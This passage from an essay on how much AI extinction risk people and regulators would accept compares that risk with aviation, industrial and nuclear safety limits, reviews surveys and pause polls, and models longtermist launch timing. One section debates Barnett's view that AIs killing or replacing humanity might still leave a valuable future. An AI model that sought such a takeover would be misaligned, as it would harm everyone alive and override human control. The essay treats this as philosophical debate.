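Noetel compares deaths per year, counting about 150 from air crashes, so a risk 4,000 times as high means 600,000 deaths a year, or about five full Dreamliners every day. The forecasts match those from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 2.1% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, including a 0.4% chance that it kills everyone. Counting 800 million deaths for a catastrophe that humanity survives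 and 8 billion for extinction gives about 45 million expected deaths, or 600,000 a year over 75 years. In this reconstruction, about two-thirds of the expected deaths come from the 0.4% chance of extinction. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% and 3% for the same outcomes, which works out to about 28,000 times the deaths from flying.

The figure of 150 deaths is somewhat low. Airline accidents killed 394 people in 2025 and an average of 198 a year over five years, according to ATC News' *IATA Releases 2025 Safety Report*. With the five-year average, the 4,000 figure falls to about 3,000.

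A bigger problem is that total deaths depend on how much people fly as well as how safe flying is. If people flew ten times as much in equally safe planes, ten times as many would die, and AI would look ten times safer by comparison. It is better to compare the risks to one person. Spread over 8 billion people, 600,000 deaths a year is a yearly risk of 1 in 13,000. Someone who takes four flights a year has a 1 in 7.5 million chance of dying in a crash each year, so AI is about 560 times as dangerous to her.

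Airlines have also made flying much safer than passengers would insist on. A traveller who values a trip at $1,000 more than it costs should accept a risk of dying of up to 1 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the actual risk. The 94% is therefore good evidence that Australians want AI companies to be as careful as airlines, but poor evidence of how much risk they would accept before choosing to do without AI.

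### What Australians said when safety had a price

Other questions in SARA were about tradeoffs. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. If the other half would accept it, the median limit is about 1%, though some of them may have been unsure. A 1% risk is 300,000 times the risk of a flight. If the same people answered this question and the one about aviation-level safety, at least 44% of them asked for aviation-level safety but did not refuse a 1% risk in exchange for these benefits.

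For a similar choice, someone with 40 years left who would gain another 20 has a calculated break-even risk of 15% at a 3% discount rate, or 10% with an ordinary level of concern for humanity's future. These figures are 10 to 15 times the survey answer, a gap that is much easier to explain than a factor of thousands.

On delay, there may be no gap. Noetel reports that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, a reduction of 0.45 percentage points per year of delay. At the death rates in the worked estimate, a selfish person under about 48 should agree, even if a successful AI would bring 1,400 years of life. Many older people also have good reason to agree, because they expect less from AI or care about their children.

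A majority also supported 50-year delays, which most of today's adults would not outlive. This is hard to reconcile with a strong wish for the benefits of AI, but it makes sense for people who expect little from the technology or care a lot about later generations.

On SARA questions that forced a choice, 72% of respondents wanted the government to prioritize managing risks over driving innovation, and 74% worried about too little regulation rather than too much. These answers show which way people lean, but not how much innovation they would give up.

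### The missing survey

SARA's 1% question comes closest to asking for a break-even risk, but a catastrophe can be much less than extinction. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* summarises a study of 272 experts in which a catastrophe is any event that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. The experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe within five years. Almost anyone should accept a 1% chance of losing $100 billion in return for 20 more years of life for everybody, but accepting a 1% chance of extinction for the same benefit is a much harder choice.

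No good survey appears to have asked a representative sample whether they would accept a stated chance of human extinction in exchange for stated benefits. Such a survey would randomly assign each respondent one probability, from perhaps 1 in 100,000 to 10%, and compare the groups' answers. It would also need to specify who would die, who would receive the benefits, and whether the alternative is to wait or to give up the AI for good, because the calculated acceptable risk differs so much between those two alternatives.

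Earlier surveys asked how likely a disaster is, and their scales would be too coarse to measure how much risk people would accept. In a questionnaire from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reproduced in GovAI's *Appendix B*, the lowest possible answer was "less than 5%", which the researchers counted as 2.5%. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) used a slider that moved in steps of 1%. Neither scale can distinguish people who would accept a risk of 1 in 200 from people who would accept 1 in a million. Yes-or-no questions are even coarser. In an October 2025 Roy Morgan poll, 25% of Australians said AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades and 75% said it does not. Someone who puts the chance at 0.5% could honestly give either answer.

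Experts have not agreed on a limit either. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about when an AI system should trigger extra precautions. The headline results do not include an acceptable probability of catastrophe. On an agreement scale from −2 to 2, letting AI companies alone set the thresholds scored −1.43, and having a single threshold for unacceptable risk scored −0.67.

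The experts also ranked nine ways of justifying a threshold, placing cost-benefit analysis second and people's preferences last. The two overlap, because cost-benefit analysis bases its value of a statistical life on people's choices.

The OECD held a public consultation alongside the expert survey. The 45 participants volunteered, and most had to create or use an online account, so their views are no guide to what the general public thinks. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, and one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

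### What existing safety rules would imply for AI

Regulators in other fields have had to put numbers on acceptable risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It treats 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, companies must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

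The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a stricter goal in 1986, that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of accidental death, or about 1 in 2 million a year. The American standard for ordinary buildings, ASCE 7, sets a target of 1 in 33,000 for the yearly chance of structural failure, excluding earthquakes, and 1 in 1.4 million for sudden collapses that spread through the building.

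The table applies these limits to an extinction risk that lasts ten years. The building targets are for failures, which don't always kill people.

| Rule | Yearly limit | Risk it would allow over ten years | How far a 10% risk exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10 times |
| British limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 100 times |
| American buildings, ordinary failure | 1 in 33,000 | 0.03% | 330 times |
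| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | 0.001% | 10,000 times |
| American buildings, sudden and widespread collapse | 1 in 1.4 million | 0.0007% | 14,000 times |
| American nuclear safety goal | 1 in 2 million | 0.0005% | 20,000 times |

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger says the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10%, and even a 10% risk would break every one of these rules. The superforecasters' estimate, a yearly risk of 1 in 13,000 per person, is just within the British limit for the public, but the AI experts' figures, at about 1 in 1,900, are well over it.

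Regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. The Health and Safety Executive considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the highest tolerable chance of killing 8 billion people is 1 in 800 billion a year. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites lowers the limit with the square of the number of deaths, which would make it billions of times smaller. These rules are for single industrial sites, and applying them to all of humanity gives limits that even a world without AI could not meet, because the risk from large asteroids alone exceeds them.

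The limits for individuals also suit activities that bring modest benefits to the people at risk. At a VSL of $10 million, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 costs a person $1,000 a year. Few people gain that much from living near a chemical plant, so the British limit is roughly what they would choose for themselves. They could accept a higher risk from a technology that doubled their lifespan without being inconsistent. But above the upper limit, the regulator normally rejects an activity no matter how large its benefits are, while the break-even formula has no such cap. The cap protects people who would bear the risk for the sake of others.

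Participants in the OECD consultation most often recommended *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), in which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the direct basis for deciding whether to release a system. They wanted companies to use risk limits to work out which AI capabilities are too dangerous without further safeguards, and then to test for those capabilities. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed saw many obstacles to setting thresholds. Of the seven obstacles listed, they agreed least that limits from other industries cannot apply to AI.

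Companies have done little in public to find out what AI risk people would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's safety policy 0% on asking the public what risk is acceptable and 0% on justifying any departure from other industries' norms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most standards for managing AI risk predate today's most capable systems, so general standards do not make up for this.

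### Why people say they would accept so little

Much of the gap between the 18% and aviation's 1 in 30 million arises because the aviation comparison doesn't require people to give anything up for safety. Nearly everyone wants a safer product on those terms. In SARA, agreement with the cautious answer fell from 94% on the aviation standard to 80% when safety meant a ten-year delay, and to about half when it meant giving up longer lives and a stable climate. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. This result has the same problem, because "proven safe" doesn't specify a level of risk and the answer doesn't show what people would give up to reach it. Respondents to such questions aren't mistaken, but they are answering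 a different question from the one in the models.

The wording of the question matters less. In a neutrally worded 2023 survey of Americans by the research group Rethink Priorities, 51% supported a pause in AI research, compared with 58% to 61% in other versions from the pollster YouGov. A wording effect of that size could not reduce an acceptable risk of 18% to 1%.

Mistakes with small probabilities explain more. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated from choices between gambles that people treat a 1% chance of a loss roughly as if it were 4%, so someone who would accept up to a 3% risk on reflection would refuse a 1% risk. That refusal is an error when the odds are known, but it is more defensible for AI, where any stated figure is a guess.

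Many people also doubt that AI would deliver the benefits. About 22% of Americans expect generative AI to be very or extremely beneficial for society, while 40% consider it very or extremely risky, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026). Such doubts can explain most of the gap on SARA's 1% question. The person whose break-even risk is 15% when AI is sure to give her another 20 years has a break-even risk of only 1.8% if she thinks her chance of getting them is one in ten. An ordinary level of concern for humanity's future lowers that to 1.1%. Only her forecast differs from the models, since her preferences are the same. Her forecast may be too pessimistic, but it is not far from that of the experts who expect modest gains in life expectancy.

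Some people do not want the benefits. *My hobby running deranged surveys* reports online polls of Americans in which only 39% thought the world would be better if everyone earned ten times as much after inflation, and 19% were opposed. In the same series, 66% said they would live forever in perfect health if they could change their mind at any time. The comparison is imperfect because the second question was about the respondent's own life, but it supports Jones's finding that longer lives justify much more risk than higher incomes. Seeing little good in great wealth is a real preference, which Jones's utility function partly captures with a high gamma.

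In the same polls, 6% thought building superintelligence was a good idea and 75% thought it was a bad one. So most Americans want to live forever, but very few want the technology that Bostrom expects to make that possible. Many may never have connected the two, since only 35% in the most recent poll believed that superhuman AI would ever be possible.

Distrust has a similar effect to doubt about the benefits. Noetel reports that only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Someone who would accept a 5% risk should refuse a stated risk of 1% if she suspects that the true figure is 10%. Axios describes a related misunderstanding, in which people inside an AI laboratory can use "a 10% chance of doom" as shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, while people outside hear it as a safety alarm. Distrust is mostly a belief about the danger, so it belongs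 in the probability of catastrophe. But some people would also object to a few companies holding so much power even if the companies were competent, and the models leave that preference out.

The best-known explanation is that people tolerate much less risk when they have not chosen it. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the money value of the benefits for activities such as hunting, skiing, flying and using electricity. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose as from those imposed on them. Dividing the worked estimate of 18% by 1,000 would give about 1 in 5,600.

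Later work gives little support for a factor that large. Otway and Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on how he had handled the data. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon to judge 30 activities and technologies. The participants accepted more risk from voluntary activities, but also from familiar ones and from those they felt able to control. Since skiing is voluntary, familiar and feels controllable, while nuclear power is none of these, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to choice.

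Slovic's later research found that people want strict rules for dangers they dread, which are those that seem catastrophic, deadly and out of control. AI fits that description well. This preference is real and the models omit it, but officials who have put a monetary value on dread have chosen a moderate one. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, values preventing a death from cancer twice as highly as preventing other deaths. Treating a death in an AI catastrophe as twice as bad as an ordinary one would lower the worker's break-even risk from 18% to between 10% and 12%.

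The models also omit people's real preference against involuntary risk, but that preference is more about who decides than about how much risk is acceptable. Someone might accept a 10% risk if her country voted for it after an open debate, but refuse a 1% risk that a company took without asking her.

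## The thresholds that longtermists accept

Longtermists count everyone who might ever live, so in their view an AI catastrophe would destroy far more than the lives of the 8 billion people alive today. They should usually wait much longer to launch AI than an ordinary citizen would for the same small gain in safety. But if waiting did not make AI any safer, many of them should launch it at risks that an ordinary citizen would refuse.

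### Why one percentage point could be worth ten million years

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars, so with 10 billion people around each star, 10^23 people could be alive at once. Computers could support many more people by simulating their minds. Bostrom assumes that one star could power 10^42 calculations a second and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 calculations a second. This gives 10^25 minds per star and 10^38 in total.

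If each life lasts a century, or about 3 billion seconds, every second of delay in settling the supercluster prevents some 30 trillion biological lives, or roughly 10^29 simulated ones. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters more than speed, because a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future while extinction loses all of it. He wrote that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

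He gave no calculation beyond noting that galaxies last for billions of years, but the arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that the settled future would last T years and that the current risk is P. Waiting D years loses a fraction D/T of that future. Lowering the risk by one point raises the chance of having it from 1 − P to 1 − P + 0.01. The two effects balance when

D/T = 0.01 / (1 − P + 0.01)

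If the future lasts a billion years and the risk is 10%, D is 11 million years. D depends on how long the future lasts but not on how many people live in it, because a larger population increases the losses from delay and from extinction in the same proportion.

On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes just 0.0000001 percentage points of risk. The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a lower threshold with a different argument. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) estimates that, as the universe expands, humanity loses only about one part in five billion of the galaxies it could reach each year. At that rate, a one-point reduction in risk would justify a delay of 50 million years. A typical middle-aged citizen should require a reduction of 0.1 to 0.3 points for each year of delay, which is at least 5 million times as much as Ord's figure implies.

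The size of the future matters when longtermists compare it with the lives of people alive today. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) gives three possible lengths for humanity's future: over 200,000 years if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, a billion years if it lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and trillions if it lasts until stars stop forming.

Even the shortest of these futures, with today's population, contains 5,000 times as many years of life as people now alive have left. Adding those years to the break-even formula, without discounting, lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 0.7% for an AI that would extend 40 remaining years of life to 1,400, and from 33% to 0.01% for one that would extend them to 60. If humanity would last a billion years, the acceptable risk for the extension to 1,400 years is about 1 in 700,000. These figures assume that the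 future would be just as long and as good without AI.

Bostrom later claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That requires 10^16 future lives, which is how many there would be if a billion people lived on Earth for a billion years. Häggström, who quotes the claim, wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking it literally. He now feels the same way about Bostrom's paper on timing.

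### Should people in the distant future count fully?

Bostrom's argument assumes that a person's welfare counts the same however many other people exist and whenever that person lives. The usual defence of the assumption about time is that a death is no less bad for happening later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would outweigh 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Even if people are impatient about their own pleasures, that doesn't justify caring less about someone else because of when they are born.

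Bostrom says that his conclusion could hold under some discounting, but ordinary rates would overturn it. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a year's delay loses about 1% of the value of everything after it. Reducing risk by one percentage point would then justify about one year of delay rather than 10 million, and a larger population would not change this.

People who hold a person-affecting view reject the argument for another reason. They think nobody suffers a loss by never being born. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, on this view, if nobody then alive would live to see the stars settled, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some of them would live that long, which would give them a strong reason to want speed as well as safety. His 2026 paper develops this second point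 and leaves the longtermist analysis for later. When critics said that the person-affecting view was remote from how societies make decisions, Bostrom replied that the view in his longtermist papers was even more remote.

Strict person-affecting views count only people who will exist anyway, which has the disturbing implication that it does not matter whether our choices create new people who live in torment. To avoid this, some philosophers count the misery of possible people but not their happiness. On that view, the loss of a happy future is no reason for caution about AI, but the chance that AI leads to a cruel one is a very strong reason.

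Barnett objects that longtermists overestimate how well anyone can predict distant effects. Forecasts become less reliable over longer periods, so he would discount the future somewhat even if later lives matter equally. He would refuse to delay AI by five years to lower existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider it for 10 percentage points. A reduction of 0.001 percentage points would justify a delay of about 10,000 years by Bostrom's arithmetic.

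Longtermists reply that extinction is unusually predictable in one respect. It is permanent, so the benefit of preventing it this century does not fade by a fixed percentage every year. One of Barnett's opponents would instead discount the distant future once, to between 1% and 10% of its full value. If the future is worth 25 million times as much as the remaining lives of people alive today, this discount hardly affects the decision. Barnett also has a moral objection, which no calculation can answer, that a theory in which everyone now alive is a rounding error does not deserve to be taken seriously.

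The philosopher David Thorstad raises the more damaging problem that humanity may not last long even if it survives this century. Suppose that every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Someone who knew that humanity would survive this century could expect 1/r centuries in total, counting this one. Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by r, so it is worth r × 1/r, or exactly one century. The result is the same whether the risk is 1% or 50%, so the value of removing it is large but not astronomical.

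Thorstad also considers a world that keeps improving, and finds that this makes safety only modestly more valuable at current estimates of the risk, according to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. For safety to be overwhelmingly valuable, humanity must be in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that ends with the risk falling to a very low level. Many longtermists expect superintelligence to end that period, since it could defend people against pandemics, wars and other AI systems. If they are right, a long delay is also dangerous because it prolongs the period.

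### When a longtermist should stop waiting

A simple model weighs these dangers against each other. Its only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a long and secure future. For each year without superintelligence, there is a probability b that something else drives humanity extinct. A launch either kills everyone, with probability P, or makes humanity permanently safe. If people launch after t years, the chance of success is

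e^(−bt) × (1 − P)

where P falls as research continues. Waiting is right as long as the chance of a safe launch, 1 − P, is growing at a proportional rate faster than b. If P falls at a continuous rate r, people should launch once it reaches

P* = b / (b + r)

This is Bostrom's rule for existing people with two changes. The risk of extinction from other causes replaces a person's own mortality, and a successful launch is assumed to be followed by no further danger. The table shows the risk at which a longtermist should stop waiting.

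| Yearly safety progress | Other extinction risk of 0.01% a year | Other extinction risk of 0.1% a year | Other extinction risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

Even someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival may therefore accept a risk of a few percent. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, while other risks run at 0.1% a year, the best delay is 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's simplest model. With that delay, humanity's chance of extinction from all causes is just under 4%.

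In the model, progress in safety could also backfire. A government that fears a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war should launch once the risk falls to 9%, while humanity as a whole should wait until it falls to 0.9%. If researchers publish a method that cuts the risk from 15% to 8%, that government may launch at once. Without the method, it would have waited another five years, and other countries might have used that time to persuade it to wait longer. This is a reason to combine safety research with agreements about when to launch, not to do less research.

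When research is fast, the model's answer is roughly proportional to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which nobody knows. The model also treats every future that follows a safe launch as equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, disputes this and concludes that longtermists should also try to improve the values, institutions and distribution of power that might become permanent in the coming century. On this view, a longtermist could wait past the point in the table if waiting would spread power more widely, or launch earlier if a pause would strengthen a dictatorship.

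### The numbers longtermists give

Longtermists who estimate how much risk reduction would justify a year of delay give much higher figures than Bostrom's arithmetic implies. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), a blog post about people who want faster AI, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put his figure at about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk. Most of that comes from the chance that a nuclear war, pandemic or other shock happens during the delay, after which worse governments might oversee the building of AI. He guessed that the chance of such a shock is about 1% a year.

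If the only harm from waiting were the deaths of people who miss the benefits, Greenblatt would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk by just 0.002 percentage points. He estimates those deaths at about 0.7% of the population each year, so he is treating an existential catastrophe as about 350 times as bad as the loss of everyone now alive. That gives the future a lot of weight, but far less than the factor of millions or more that a billion-year future would imply.

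The timing model gives nearly the same answer as Greenblatt's first figure. If other risks are 0.1% a year and AI risk is 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers AI risk by at least 0.09 percentage points. That is close to the typical citizen's requirement, so the factor of millions almost disappears. The longtermist and the citizen would support many of the same delays, though the longtermist worries about humanity dying during the delay and the citizen worries about dying herself. They disagree more as the risk falls. If safety progress cuts AI risk by a tenth each year, someone who cares only about existing people's years of life should launch when the risk reaches about 6%, while the longtermist should wait until it reaches 0.9%.

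Another commenter on Grace's post thought any chance of extinction above 1 in 10,000 was absurd. In the timing model, with safety progress of 10% a year, that limit is right only if other extinction risks are about 1 in 100,000 a year. A 20% risk would take 72 years to fall to that limit.

### When waiting does not help

Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 30% and no amount of research can lower it. The 50-year-old worker in the worked estimate, whose break-even risk is 18%, should refuse the AI forever.

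A longtermist may have to accept launching superintelligence even at a very high risk of catastrophe. If other risks stay at 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years without superintelligence. If a successful launch would secure a billion years, the break-even risk is 1 − 1,000/1,000,000,000, or 99.9999%. One participant in the forum exchange about common sense personally took this side, and would be unhappy with an endless delay even if the risk were very high. Jones's patient planner similarly switches to favoring AI once it can save a shrinking population.

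In practice nobody could be sure that research would never help, and a longtermist can accept a long delay to find out. Waiting a century in this example loses about a tenth of the expected future, but the wait is worthwhile if research during that time has at least a one-in-four chance of eliminating the 30% risk.

The reversal also depends on humanity having no other way to reach a long future. People might reduce the other risks without this AI, or raise human intelligence gradually and build superintelligence much later. If they would reach the same future a million years late, refusing this AI would lose them only 0.02% of it by Ord's measure. A longtermist should then refuse if the risk of catastrophe is any higher than 0.02%. The longtermist's break-even risk can therefore be almost anything between zero and 100%, depending on how well humanity would do without the technology.

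### Would a future without humans be worthless?

The calculations so far assume that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. In 2025 Barnett argued that the usual longtermist case for delay is wrong to assume this. AIs that killed or replaced humanity might go on to build a civilisation across the galaxy, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone could leave none behind. A utilitarian who counts every being's welfare equally has no reason to care whether those beings are human. In Barnett's view, people who treat the end of humanity as the loss of all future value favour their own species, a preference that utilitarians traditionally reject.

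He accepts that the deaths of everyone alive would be terrible. But the same people would benefit from faster medical progress, so he thinks the decision should depend mostly on their interests. A ten-year pause that halved a 2% risk of extinction would save about 80 million people in expectation, while about 680 million would die of other causes during the pause. If AI could have saved most of those 680 million, the pause would do more harm than good to people alive today.

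Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could still argue for delay, for example by showing that AIs would not be conscious or would cause immense suffering. He complains that longtermists seldom make that case. Many of them think AIs probably could be conscious.

His critics reply that they care about what the AIs would do, not what species they are. One would be fairly content to leave the universe to aliens, expecting them to achieve 50% to 90% of the value that humans would, but expects only 10% to 30% from AIs that seize power. Another points out that children share their parents' genes and culture, so they will probably care about much the same things, whereas an AI that takes over may not. Barnett answers that AIs could turn out closer to us than aliens would, because they learn from human writing and people will shape their goals. With so little evidence either way, he would not assume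 that an AI civilisation is better or worse.

Barnett, a preference utilitarian, values the satisfaction of preferences and thinks that even strange ones count if the mind that has them is complex enough. In the comments on Grace's post, Greenblatt replies that even on this theory, some AI-run worlds could be many orders of magnitude better than others. If so, it matters a great deal which AIs take over, and it might still be worth delaying to get better ones.

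Barnett's position works only if an AI-run future would be worth nearly as much as a human-run one, or more. Avoiding a takeover gains only the difference in value between the two. If the AI-run future is worth 20% as much, avoiding a one-percentage-point risk of takeover is still worth about 8 million years of delay on Bostrom's assumptions. If it is worth 90% as much, the figure is about 1 million years. Someone who knew nothing about which future would be better might be justified in valuing them equally, but even slight evidence that AIs would do worse would restore the longtermist case for a long delay.

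The argument also has less force against ordinary citizens than against utilitarians. Many people want humanity to continue, and this wish doesn't rest on a mistake about utilitarianism. Barnett thinks the wish is weak. He expects that most people would choose a century in utopia, followed by a painless end and replacement by aliens, over two hellish years followed by painful deaths and a new human population. He is probably right, but people could choose this way because the second option is so horrible for everyone alive, and still put great weight on humanity's survival.

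### Thresholds by view

A threshold makes sense only alongside the question it answers. The table's figures for when to stop waiting assume safety progress of 10% a year.

| Question | View | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What risk is acceptable if the alternative is never having the AI? | Jones: 10% growth, gamma of 2 | 4.9% |
| | Jones: the same, with mortality halved | 29% |
| | Bostrom in 2026: existing people, years of life only | 97% |
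| | 50-year-old worker in the worked estimate | 18% |
| | Longtermist, if humanity would reach the same future a million years later | 0.02% |
| | Longtermist, if humanity would otherwise last about 1,000 years | Over 99.9% |
| At what risk should people stop waiting and launch? | Existing people, years of life only, 0.8% yearly mortality | 6% |
| | Longtermist, other extinction risks of 0.1% a year | 0.9% |
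| How much risk must a year's delay remove? | Typical middle-aged citizen | 0.1 to 0.3 points |
| | Greenblatt, including outside shocks | 0.1 points |
| | Greenblatt, counting only deaths during the delay | 0.002 points |
| | Bostrom in 2003, for a billion-year future | 0.0000001 points |
| | Ord, counting only galaxies lost | 0.00000002 points |

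## What the gap means for the politics of a pause

Longtermism would require people alive today to make far larger sacrifices than most of them would vote for. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, conclude that no democratic government could keep up a longtermist policy. They want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which they argue already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

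### The case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a total risk of at least 17%. For the average American, this means about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

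They propose a set of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new germs, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in three steps:

- The measures lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, because some people would survive a catastrophe. That saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
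- At a VSL of $7 million, near the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the measures pass the test even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs. If they also use a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

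The 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgment rather than a measurement, but even on the most cautious inputs, the measures need to reduce risk by only about 0.06 points for their benefits to match their costs. A bigger limitation is that AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. Most of the rest is for protection against pandemics.

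A strongly longtermist government would go much further. It might pay researchers to stay away from technologies that pose even tiny risks, build self-sufficient colonies underground, and cut pensions and medical care to fund all this. Shulman and Thornley think refusing such a policy would sacrifice little safety, because the most effective measures pass the ordinary test anyway and later ones add less. For example, if safer laboratories and better monitoring would each halve the risk from engineered germs, whichever comes first removes half the original risk and the other removes only a quarter.

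They also give longtermists a role in persuading voters. If Americans became willing to pay $5 a year each for refuges that would help humanity recover from a catastrophe, cost-benefit analysis would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

### Does the argument extend to a pause?

Shulman and Thornley count missing out on cures and other new technology among the burdens of a longtermist policy. A pause could impose the same burdens, so whether people who aren't longtermists could support one depends on how much risk it removes.

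The $400 billion comes to about $1,200 per American. At a VSL of $10 million, spending that much is worthwhile if it lowers a person's risk of death by 0.012 points. A year's delay of transformative AI costs more, even if the AI would bring only the modest success in the worked estimate:

- **Income.** If AI would raise growth from 2% to 5%, a year's delay leaves people about 3% poorer in every later year than they would have been. For a 40-year-old this is worth between $18,000 and $39,000, depending on gamma, or as much as removing 0.2 to 0.4 points of risk.
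- **Medicine.** About 0.8% of the world's people die each year. If AI would halve that, a year's delay costs the lives of 0.4% of the population. The loss is less than half as large if analysts count years of life instead of deaths, because most people who die in a given year are old.

Together these costs equal roughly 0.3 to 0.8 points of risk. But a pause also gives everyone another year before the dangerous launch, which is worth about 0.4 points if the launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the costs are at the high end of the range, a year's pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.4 points. At the low end, it is worthwhile even if it does not lower the risk.

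At a 10% risk, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can therefore support a pause. Research that removed a tenth of the danger each year would lower the risk by one percentage point in the first year. If the risk is only 1%, the extra year is worth much less, and the pause would have to lower the risk by 0.3 to 0.75 percentage points. It would be difficult for research to remove that much of the danger, 30% to 75%, in a single year.

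The claim that longtermism adds little extra safety is weaker for a pause. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people who care only about existing people's years of life should launch after about 11 years, when the risk is 6%. A longtermist who puts other extinction risks at 0.1% a year should wait another 18 years, until the risk is 0.9%. Returns do diminish, as Shulman and Thornley expect, since the first 11 of those roughly 29 years provide almost three-quarters of the reduction in risk. But the extra 18 years still lower the risk of extinction by five percentage points, which is not a small difference.

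A pause also burdens people less evenly than a tax would. A government can spread a $400 billion tax bill over the whole population, but a delayed cure harms the people who die waiting for it.

### What polls find about pauses and bans

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. In a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 71% said it was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from September 2026, reports that Americans want AI to slow down but not to stop.

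Majorities also support a temporary pause. Rethink Priorities told respondents in its 2023 poll that technology leaders disagreed about a pause, and twice as many supported one as opposed it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% in the summer of 2025 favoured a pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 68% supported a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

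The most informative poll is from June 2026, because it varied the alternative to a pause. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports how 1,007 likely voters answered several forced choices in which one option was a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research proves they would be safe.

| Poll | What respondents chose or supported | For | Against |
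|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | A pause on some AI research | 51% | 25% |
| Verasight, July and August 2025 | A temporary pause until regulation is stronger | 67% | 16% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban rather than no regulation | 63% | 17% |
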